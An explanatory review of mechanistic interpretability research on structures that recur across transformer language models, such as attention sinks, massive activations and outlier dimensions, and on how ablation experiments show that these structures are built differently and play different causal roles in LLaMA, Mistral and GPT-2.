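# Structures that recur across neural networks but play different causal roles

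## Structure, causal function and the universality hypothesis

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Researchers keep finding the same conspicuous structures in networks trained by different groups on different data. In most large language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token of the input (a token is a word or a piece of one), even when that token means little. A handful of internal values are thousands of times larger than the rest. Some coordinates of a model's internal vectors are extreme on nearly every input, and in some layers a single row of weights produces far larger output than the other rows.

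Experiments that remove a structure found in many neural networks give reason to doubt that it does the same job in all of them. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, deleted one unusually strong row of weights from each of 22 models of text and DNA. The change in loss, which measures prediction error, ranged from a 0.79% fall to a 698.87% rise, and was very small in most of the models.

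### The parts of a transformer

The structures occur in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer holds one vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. Every layer computes an update to that vector and adds it on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

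$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where Attn is the attention step, MLP is the feed-forward step and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention update. Layers only ever add. A very large number that an early layer writes into the stream therefore stays there until a later layer writes its opposite.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's stream: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the head's output at position $i$, are

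$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This conversion of scores into weights is the softmax, and its denominator forces the weights at each position to sum to exactly one. Even when no token in the input is relevant to a head, the head still has 100% of its attention to distribute. Suppose it gives the first token a score of 5 and nine other tokens a score of 0. The first token then receives 94% of the attention. What the head adds to the stream depends on the value vector at that token: if the value is close to zero, so is most of the output.

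The sums run only over positions up to $i$ because language models apply a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first position is a special case. The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing else in the input affects its vector at any layer. Every later token can attend to it.

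Before each attention or feed-forward step, most current models normalise a copy of the stream, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. A common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i} h_i^2}.$$

In RMS normalization, one very large entry shrinks all the others. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a single entry of 2,622 raises the root mean square to at least about 41. Dividing by that reduces an ordinary entry of 0.2 to less than 0.005 before the gain is applied. The next step therefore receives almost the same vector regardless of what else the token's residual stream contained.

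The feed-forward step works on each token separately. In the gated version that many recent models use, it computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The output matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ has one row for each coordinate of the residual stream, and row $k$ produces the number that the layer adds to coordinate $k$.

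### Four structures that recur

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens regardless of its meaning. The most common kind is the position-zero sink, at the first position of the input (called position 1 in some sources). Some models always place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B falls on the BOS token in a typical prompt. To compare models, Gu and colleagues count the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. On ordinary text, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B exceeded this threshold, and sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters. Earlier researchers had called the same pattern "null attention" or, in the BERT model, a "no-op"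 (a computing term for an instruction that does nothing), and both names reflect a guess about what the pattern is for.

Massive activations are single numbers in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times its layer's median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values in one layer, with a median size of 0.2. The four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The model's massive activations always occur in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

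An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that has extreme values for most input tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on 50,000 text fragments and ranked all the last-layer values by size. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. By this definition, opt-13b has 4 outlier dimensions and qwen-14b has 38, out of several thousand coordinates in each.

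The grid below uses invented numbers to show how a massive activation differs from an outlier dimension. It puts both in one layer for comparison, but Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer of the models they studied.

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.3 | 2,400 | 9.1 | −0.1 |
| The | −0.2 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
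| cat | 0.1 | −0.3 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| sat | 0.4 | 0.2 | 9.8 | −0.3 |

The massive activation is one cell under coordinate 2, and the outlier dimension is the whole column under coordinate 3. The two are also distinct in real models. Using an older definition of outlier features, Sun and colleagues found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none shared a coordinate with a massive activation.

High-gain rows are part of a model's weights, whereas the other three structures appear only when the model processes an input. A high-gain row is a row of a feed-forward layer's output matrix whose output is far larger than that of the layer's other rows. Tzanakakis and colleagues record each row's largest output over all tokens of a test input and divide it by the layer's median. They count a row as high-gain if this activation ratio is at least 5. The highest ratio is 3,959 in Llama-7B and 1,714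 in Mistral-7B. In Evo2-7B, a model of DNA, it is only 2.22, so the model has no high-gain row by this test.

Massive activations and attention sinks often fall on the same tokens, but *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* argues that they are distinct mechanisms. It traces the overlap largely to normalising before each step, and changing that design in experiments separated the two. It also assigns them different functions: massive activations act across the whole depth of the model, much like fixed parameters, while sinks adjust the output of individual heads.

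### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks converge on the same internals is older than this work on language models. Its best-known statement is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that classify images. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. The third of its three "speculative claims" is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

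The evidence at the time was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. Researchers had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Olah and colleagues also warned that two neurons in different networks may respond to the same images but detect different features, such as fur texture and dog bodies. Their case for the curve detectors separated evidence about how earlier layers build the feature from evidence about how later layers use it. That precaution is important for the four structures above, because researchers usually identify them by size and position alone.

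Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training. Weak universality holds only that models share common principles, which each implements with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments with small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups favoured the weak form. Barez and colleagues word the distinction slightly differently, saying that models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation under weak universality, and on internal representations as well under strong universality. They too find less support for the strong form.

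Much of the practical value of interpretability depends on whether universality holds. Analysing a network in detail is slow, and researchers have mostly done it on small models or on single examples of large ones. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, those findings carry over to the models people use, and that if it fails, the field should put its effort into automated methods that can examine each important model directly. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" if universality holds. Otherwise, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular social importance and hope that these did not change every year. When a strange-looking component recurs across models but plays different causal roles, an engineer who finds it dispensable in one model may ruin another by deleting it there.

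However, neither form of the hypothesis quite fits sinks and massive activations. The weak form describes models that share an algorithm but encode it differently. Sinks and massive activations look the same from model to model, but the computation that relies on them may differ. Researchers still disagree about whether a universality claim should concern shared algorithms or shared visible form.

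### Ablation, dependence and causal role

Measurement alone can show that two models contain the same structure, but finding out what the structure does requires an intervention. This is usually ablation, which means removing a component and recording what changes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation must replace that output with some value.

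Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the network's performance least. The choice between zero and the mean can reverse a conclusion. For example, suppose a network has two internal units, where unit A passes on the input $x$ and unit B always outputs 10. The network's output is $y = \max(0, A + B - 10)$, so the intact network returns $x$ whenever $x \geq 0$.

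| Input $x$ | Intact output | B set to zero | B set to its mean (10) | A set to zero | A set to its mean (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Under zero ablation the two units look equally vital, because removing either one drops the output to 0 on every input. This shows that the network needs the number 10 from somewhere, but a researcher who ran only this test would take B for an important part of the computation. Under mean ablation, removing A leaves an output that no longer tracks the input, while removing B changes nothing, which shows that B carries no information about the input. A researcher who ran only mean ablation might therefore discard B as useless.

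Real models behave the same way. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity on a standard text (how uncertain the model is about the next token) rose from 5.47 to infinity. It stayed at 5.47 when they instead set those activations to their average values.

Many researchers prefer mean ablation for this kind of reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that the mean comes closer to withholding information because it is the best general guess at the missing value. A zero can also push later layers into conditions that never arose in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive method on these grounds, and found that using it meant keeping more components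 to preserve performance. In image networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation, probably because many units in such networks are inactive on most images, which would make zero the more typical value.

Mean ablation cannot show what a model uses the first position for if every input begins with the same token, such as BOS. Because of the causal mask, each component's output at that position is identical for every input, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing, even if the model relies on that output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves the position out of its ablations for this reason.

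A model's dependence on a structure is the amount by which performance falls when the structure is ablated. This amount is specific to the replacement value and the measure of performance used. In experiments by Macocco and colleagues, zeroing the outlier dimensions cut next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in pythia-12b, but only from 42.7% to 42.5% in opt-13b. These figures show that pythia-12b depends on its outlier dimensions far more than opt-13b does, but not what either model uses them for.

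That further fact is the structure's causal role, or causal function, which is what interventions show the rest of the network uses it for. Two models can depend equally on a structure that plays a different role in each. For example, both might lose the same accuracy when an experimenter blocks all attention to the first token. In one model, the sink has a value vector near zero, and heads attend to it when they have no useful output to contribute. In the other, it has a substantial value vector, which gives every later token a shared signal. Zeroing only the value vector, without changing the attention weights, would distinguish them, because the first model would hardly change and the second would lose its signal. Low dependence can also mislead, because a second component may perform the same function and compensate for the loss of the first.

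Given these definitions, the universality hypothesis can be divided into structural and functional claims, as well as into strong and weak versions. Structural universality means that the same recognisable form appears in many trained networks, and functional universality means that the form plays the same causal role wherever it appears. The structural claim has broad support for attention sinks in language models, but researchers have not agreed on their function. A review of that literature in *BOS Summary* (2026) cites one line of work in which the sink is an implicit no-op that limits how much tokens mix, and another in which it encodes global information that shapes the model's output. One of these accounts may be wrong, or each may be right about different models, in which case the same form has different functions.

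## How different models build an attention sink at the first position

Almost every language model that researchers have examined has an attention sink at the first position, but its cause differs between models. The sink comes from the causal mask in LLaMA models, from the BOS token in Mistral-7B, and from a learned vector that marks the first position in GPT-2.

### How common the sink is

The usual measure is the sink rate, the share of heads that pass the threshold test from Gu and colleagues. For position $k$, a text of $T$ tokens and a threshold $\epsilon$, the average attention that the position receives in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and the resulting rate, are

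$$\bar a_k^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{\ell,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\big[\bar a_k^{\ell,h} > \epsilon\big],$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads in each, and positions count from one. The usual settings are $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. A head that spread its attention evenly over such a text would give the first token an average of about 0.07, so a head needs about four times that to count. The threshold is a convention, and the rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons are only fair at a fixed length.

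The sink appears even when the text is meaningless. When Gu and colleagues fed in random tokens, the sink rate was still 70% in GPT2-XL, 75% in Mistral-7B and 91% in LLaMA3-8B. In models of about 60 million parameters that they trained from scratch, the sink appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

The first hint that the models build their sinks differently came from another test, in which Gu and colleagues repeated a single token for the whole length of the input. The sink rate fell to zero in Mistral-7B and two LLaMA models but was still 62% in GPT2-XL. The results differ because the models represent position differently. LLaMA and Mistral use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. RoPE changes the attention scores but not the value vectors. If every token is the same, every value vector is the same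 too, and so is every weighted average of them. All positions then have identical residual streams, and nothing distinguishes the first. GPT-2 instead adds a different learned vector to the residual stream at each position, so the first position differs from the rest even when all the tokens are the same.

### LLaMA: an attention output with nothing mixed in

Some LLaMA models place a BOS token before every text, so this token is an obvious candidate for the cause of the sink. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed it and measured the sink rate again, as a percentage. They also computed the rate over only the later layers, because an average over the whole network can hide a change confined to the first few.

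| Model | BOS token | All layers | From the second layer | From the third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | present | 93.69 | 95.52 | 95.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | removed | 89.40 | 92.28 | 95.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | present | 90.32 | 92.07 | 91.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | removed | 79.49 | 84.79 | 90.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | present | 87.45 | 88.27 | 87.91 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | removed | 1.87 | 1.93 | 1.92 |

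In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the BOS token makes almost no difference to the sink from the third layer on. Since the model has 32 layers, the averages also imply that about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second have the sink with the BOS token, and almost none in either layer without it. The model can therefore build the sink from any first token, but needs two layers to do it.

Peng and colleagues trace this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output is that token's own value vector. At every later position, the output is a weighted average of several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector.

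They formalise this with a simplified model in which every value vector has length one and makes the same angle with a shared direction $u$:

$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\, s_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle and $s_i$ is a random unit vector at right angles to $u$. The dot product of a value vector with itself is 1, and with a different value vector it is $\alpha^2$ on average. If a head gives the tokens weights $p_i$, its output is $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$. Expanding the squared length gives

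$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 + \alpha^2\sum_{i \neq j} p_i p_j = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2,$$

because the weights sum to one. At the first position a single weight equals 1, so the sum of squares is 1 and the expected squared length is also 1, the largest possible value. A token that attends equally to ten positions has a sum of squares of 0.1. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.5, its expected squared length is only 0.55.

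Measurements are consistent with the direction of this effect. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token, the average length of the attention output is 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. However, the first two positions differ by only about 6%, so length alone would be a weak cue for telling them apart. Experiments described below suggest that the model does not use length as the cue.

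Feed-forward steps in the first two layers then amplify the difference into a very long vector, as the section on massive activations describes. After those two layers, the vector at the first position points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Each later attention step therefore receives almost the same normalised vector there for every input, and computes almost the same key from it.

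An attention head has a sink at the first position if its queries align with the first token's key. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that this key is shorter than other tokens' keys, but its attention scores are high because the angle between it and the queries is small. This alignment is also visible in the weights. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that one coordinate of the normalised vector at the first position in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B is 263 times the average size of the others. The key at that position is therefore close to a multiple of a single row of the key matrix. In the heads whose query matrix lines up best with this key, its score is positive for nearly every token in the text.

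### Mistral: a sink that depends on the BOS token

The same removal has the opposite result in Mistral-7B, where the sink rate drops from 87.45% to 1.87% and does not recover in later layers. Prediction improves slightly, with the loss falling from 2.44 to 2.39. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rises from 2.66 to 2.79 even though the sink remains.

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B also respond differently when the BOS token is moved. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, swapped it with the token at position 16. Llama-2-7B then had two sinks, with rates of 92% at the first position and 76% at the sixteenth. In Mistral-7B the sink mostly followed the token, with rates of 17% at the first position and 64% at the sixteenth. Either the BOS token or the first position is thus enough to trigger a sink in LLaMA models, while Mistral depends mainly on the token.

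Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. Later tokens in a long text cannot attend to the first token, so they argue that Mistral's training did not favor a sink tied to position. This explanation is doubtful. Gu and colleagues trained small models with sliding windows and tested them on text without a BOS token, and a sink still formed on the first token when the window was large enough. Peng and colleagues did not train two models that differed only in the window, so the cause could be something else in Mistral's training.

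Kiya and colleagues also go slightly too far in saying that Mistral relies entirely on the BOS token. When they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, with no BOS token present, Mistral's sink rate there rose from 3.7% to 15.1%. The effect was much weaker than in any other model they tried, but it suggests that Mistral has a faint version of the positional mechanism.

### GPT-2: a query bias and a positional vector

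GPT-2 marks positions by adding a learned vector $p_i$ to the embedding of the token at position $i$. It also adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every query and key. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show how these parts combine to produce a sink. If $x_i$ is the input to a head at position $i$, then the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, before scaling, is

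$$s_{ij} = (x_iW_Q + b_Q)(x_jW_K + b_K)^\top = x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + x_iW_Qb_K^\top + b_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Qb_K^\top.$$

The two terms that contain the key bias $b_K$ do not depend on $j$. They raise all of a token's scores equally, and the softmax cancels anything that does so. That leaves the match between the contents of the two tokens, $x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top$, and the term

$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top,$$

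which depends only on the token that receives the attention. If $\Delta_1$ is large, every later token gives a high score to the first position, whatever either token means.

In GPT-2, the first position gets a high attention score because of how its positional vector interacts with the query bias. The first layer's feed-forward step turns the positional vector $p_1$ into a vector with extreme values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In most layers, the query bias multiplied by the key weights, $b_QW_K^\top$, is also largest in those three coordinates, so the dot product of the two vectors is very large. At other positions, the processed positional vector tends to point away from the query bias, which lowers the score.

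Ran-Milo and colleagues define this processed vector as $p_i$ plus the first feed-forward step's output for $p_i$ alone. This is an approximation because the real step receives the token and its position together. At the first position, the approximation has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the change the positional vector actually causes in the feed-forward step. The median similarity drops to 0.76 if the calculation includes the rest of the first layer.

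They then tested the account by altering the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as it ran on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each sample to the first position, across layers 4 to 11. The average was 0.563 in the unaltered model.

| Change to the model | Share of the sink left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
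| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 44.7% |
| Replace the first positional vector with the second | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed positional signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Make the same swap with the raw positional vectors | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Skip every feed-forward step | 50.3% |
| Remove all positional vectors | 17.5% |
| Set three columns of the key matrix to zero, at the extreme coordinates | 65.2% |
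| Set three random columns of the key matrix to zero | 100.0% |

At the lowest figures, the sink is completely gone. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first position about 0.034 on this measure, or 6% of the intact value. Swapping the processed signals reduces attention to the first position to that level, and replacing the first positional vector reduces it to half that.

The swaps also show that later layers use the positional signal after the first feed-forward step has transformed it. Exchanging the transformed signals destroys the sink at the first position, but exchanging the raw vectors at the same point in the network has almost no effect. The identity of the first token hardly matters, since deleting its embedding leaves 99.7% of the sink. In Mistral, by contrast, the sink depends on which token comes first.

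The evidence for the query bias is weaker. Without the bias, the model still gives the first position 0.251 of its attention, about seven times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. The bias accounts for a little over half of the effect, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other contributors remain unidentified. Skipping every feed-forward step is also a crude way to test the role of the first feed-forward step, because it disrupts the whole network.

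### Why no single part is essential

The position-zero sink appears in models that lack any one of these parts. LLaMA and Mistral have no query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite earlier work that found sinks in transformers with no feed-forward steps. Gu and colleagues trained six small models that differed only in how they represent position. The sink rate was 18% with RoPE, 33% with learned positional vectors like GPT-2's, and 20% with no representation of position.

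The GPT-2 circuit therefore cannot be the general explanation of sinks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures must use different circuits. But a model without one of that circuit's parts may build a close substitute from something else. They themselves note that if some coordinate of the residual stream is constant, the row of the query matrix that multiplies it adds the same vector to every query, as a bias would. A LLaMA model could in principle contain the same computation in a different place.

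### Making a sink at another position

If the causal mask creates the sink in LLaMA models, any token that can attend only to itself should become a sink. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by blocking the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, without changing the mask for later tokens. That token became a new sink, and the same intervention worked in Llama-3-8B.

Kiya and colleagues ran a similar test on five models that use RoPE. They forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, either in every layer or in just some early ones, and measured the sink rate at that position. The inputs had no BOS token.

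| Model | Unaltered | Forced in all layers | Forced in layers 1 to 3 | Forced in layer 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 77.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 47.4% | 0.4% |
| pythia-1b | 0.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 13.9% |

In all five models, the early layers account for about nine-tenths of the effect, and forcing self-attention only in middle or late layers does nothing. But the circuit's location within the early layers varies, even among models in which the same intervention creates a sink. Layer 1 alone is nearly sufficient in pythia-1b but has almost no effect in Qwen2-7B.

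Forcing a token to attend to itself changes both where its attention goes and what its attention output contains. Kiya and colleagues separated these two effects using runs of identical tokens. Each token in such a run spreads its attention over all the earlier ones, but its output is still a single unmixed value vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position in the run developed massive activations. Adding one different token near the start prevented them from that point on, and the attention sink returned to the beginning of the text. So the unmixed output causes the massive activations, and self-attention matters because it produces that output.

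The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. When one token among 64 was different, the sink rate at the first position reached 68–80% in the two LLaMA models and 42–55% in Qwen2-7B, but only 7–16% in Mistral. It stayed below 1% in pythia-1b, although forced self-attention works well in that model on ordinary text. Kiya and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

What do later layers detect in an unmixed output? Li and colleagues argue that it is variance, meaning how much the output changes from one input to another. They computed the average value vector $\mu$ in each layer and stretched one token's attention output $o$ away from it:

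$$o' = \mu + \lambda(o - \mu).$$

Increasing $\lambda$ made the token a stronger sink. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ lengthened its distinctive part just as much but did not produce a sink.

The comparison shows that the cue is the size of the token's own part $o - \mu$ relative to the average part $\mu$, not the length of the whole vector. The successful intervention enlarges only the token's own part, while multiplying the whole vector enlarges both parts equally and leaves the output's direction unchanged. The equation from Peng and colleagues leads to the same conclusion if $\alpha u$ stands for the average. Mixing several value vectors leaves the $\alpha^2$ term unchanged and shrinks only the other term, so the token's own part is largest relative to the average at the first position.

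Peng and colleagues describe the direction of the attention output at the first position as unusually stable across inputs, while Li and colleagues describe it as unusually variable. The equation supports Li and colleagues, because the output at the first position is unmixed, and unmixed outputs lie farther from the shared direction $u$ than mixed ones do. If so, the stable direction that later heads respond to must come mostly from the feed-forward steps, which turn many different unmixed outputs into nearly the same vector.

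### Whether rotary encoding plays a part

Ruscio (2025), in slides for the NeurIPS conference, offers a rival explanation for models with RoPE, arguing that RoPE itself makes the first token special. The rotation angle at the first position is zero, so the first token's key is the only one RoPE leaves unrotated, which gives the other tokens a stable target.

Kiya and colleagues tested this by giving the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. If the missing rotation caused the sink, the sink should have weakened considerably. Among the five models, it weakened most in Qwen2-7B, from 81.7% to 79.3%. Gu and colleagues also found a sink in a model they trained without any positional encoding. Together, these results are strong evidence that RoPE is not the main cause. RoPE could still play a smaller role, such as influencing how the sink forms during training, because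 Kiya and colleagues' experiment changed only the keys, and only in finished models.

Other work also finds that the causal mask can supply information about position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces the signal to the softmax denominator, which has one term for each token a query can attend to and so grows along the text. It also reports that sinks are anchored to tokens rather than positions. The experiments that moved the BOS token support this for Mistral, but only partly for LLaMA, where the first position keeps a sink even when the BOS token is moved elsewhere.

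### Secondary sinks

Some models also form sinks much later in the text, which an unmixed attention output cannot easily explain. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched 11 model families for tokens whose residual stream points in almost the same direction as the BOS token's (cosine similarity above 0.95). Some of these tokens become sinks at the same layer as the BOS token and remain sinks through the rest of the network. Others, which they call secondary sinks, look like ordinary tokens until the middle layers, then receive a smaller but still substantial share of attention for 2 to 22 layers.

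In DeepSeek-14B, a model based on Qwen, the most closely examined secondary sinks appear at layer 22, at positions as late as 9,530. They are mostly uninformative tokens such as line breaks, spaces and single digits. The feed-forward step in that layer converts several unrelated input directions into the direction of the BOS sink. Preparation for the sink starts in earlier layers. Replacing a future sink's internal vectors there with those of an average token often prevented the sink from forming, and worked better the later the layer.

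Secondary sinks are common in the larger Qwen models, but Wong and colleagues found none in Llama-3.1, CodeLlama or Mathstral. Training on mathematics seems to greatly increase their number. Wong and colleagues counted 32 secondary sinks in Qwen2.5-7B and 95,854 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 30 worked solutions to mathematics problems.

These tokens attend to thousands of others before they become sinks, so their attention outputs need not be unmixed. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their account covers sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text. For now, secondary sinks suggest that a single model can learn several ways to produce the same sink direction.

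The layer at which the main sink appears also varies between models. In Wong and colleagues' layer numbering, it appears at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 5 in Qwen2.5-14B and layer 6 in Qwen3-4B. Peng and colleagues independently found that the sink starts late in Qwen3-4B, at about the same depth. The two-layer circuit they describe in LLaMA therefore cannot apply unchanged to every model with a position-zero sink.

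### One mechanism or several

The circuits in LLaMA and GPT-2 are broadly similar. In both, something distinguishes the first token from the others, an early feed-forward step turns that difference into a few extreme coordinates, and later heads have queries that match the resulting key. The models differ in what distinguishes the first token and in how the queries come to match the key.

| Model | What marks the token | What makes the queries match | An intervention that removes most of the sink |
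|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | An unmixed attention output; also the BOS token | Alignment between the query and key matrices | Repeating one token throughout the input |
| Mistral-7B | Mainly the BOS token | Not yet traced | Removing the BOS token |
| GPT-2 | The first positional vector | Partly the query bias | Replacing the first positional vector |

These differences matter in practice because they change what an intervention does. Removing the BOS token almost abolishes the sink in Mistral but leaves it intact in the later layers of LLaMA. Repeating one token abolishes the sink in LLaMA but not in GPT2-XL. To predict the result of an experiment, or to suppress the sink in a trained model, a researcher would need to know which circuit that model has. Ran-Milo and colleagues reasonably warn that a method for suppressing sinks may work in one architecture and fail in another.

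These circuits could still be variants of a single design, which is roughly what the weak form of universality predicts. How much they share is unclear, because researchers have mostly tested each circuit only in the models where they found it. All five models in the self-attention experiments by Kiya and colleagues use RoPE, so it is unknown whether an unmixed attention output would also create a sink in GPT-2. Two of the five, Qwen2-7B and pythia-1b, also have query biases. Setting those biases to zero would show whether the GPT-2 circuit operates alongside the LLaMA one, without any new training.

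## What first-position sinks do in language models

Researchers have proposed at least five functions for the position-zero sink. In some accounts it is a no-op sink, which lets an attention head add almost nothing to the residual stream. In others it is a broadcast sink, which supplies a signal that many tokens share. The evidence comes from different models and interventions, so two accounts can each be right about the models they describe.

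### Evicting the first tokens

When a language model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid computing them again. The cache grows during a long conversation, and one way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that this makes the model's predictions worse as soon as the first few tokens leave the cache. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 in the cache. The model's perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020.

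The meaning of those four tokens hardly matters, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced them. Xiao and colleagues argue that models put excess attention on the first tokens because softmax weights must sum to one. Evicting those tokens removes a large term from the softmax denominator. If the first token had 80% of a head's attention, evicting it makes the weights on all the other tokens five times larger, and a head that added very little to the residual stream now adds far more.

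The damage varies greatly between models. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

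Not all the models tokenize text the same way, so comparisons are useful only within rows. Eviction multiplies perplexity by about 1.5 in Falcon-7B and 1.8 in Pythia-12B, but by 31 in MPT-7B and 350 in Llama-2-7B.

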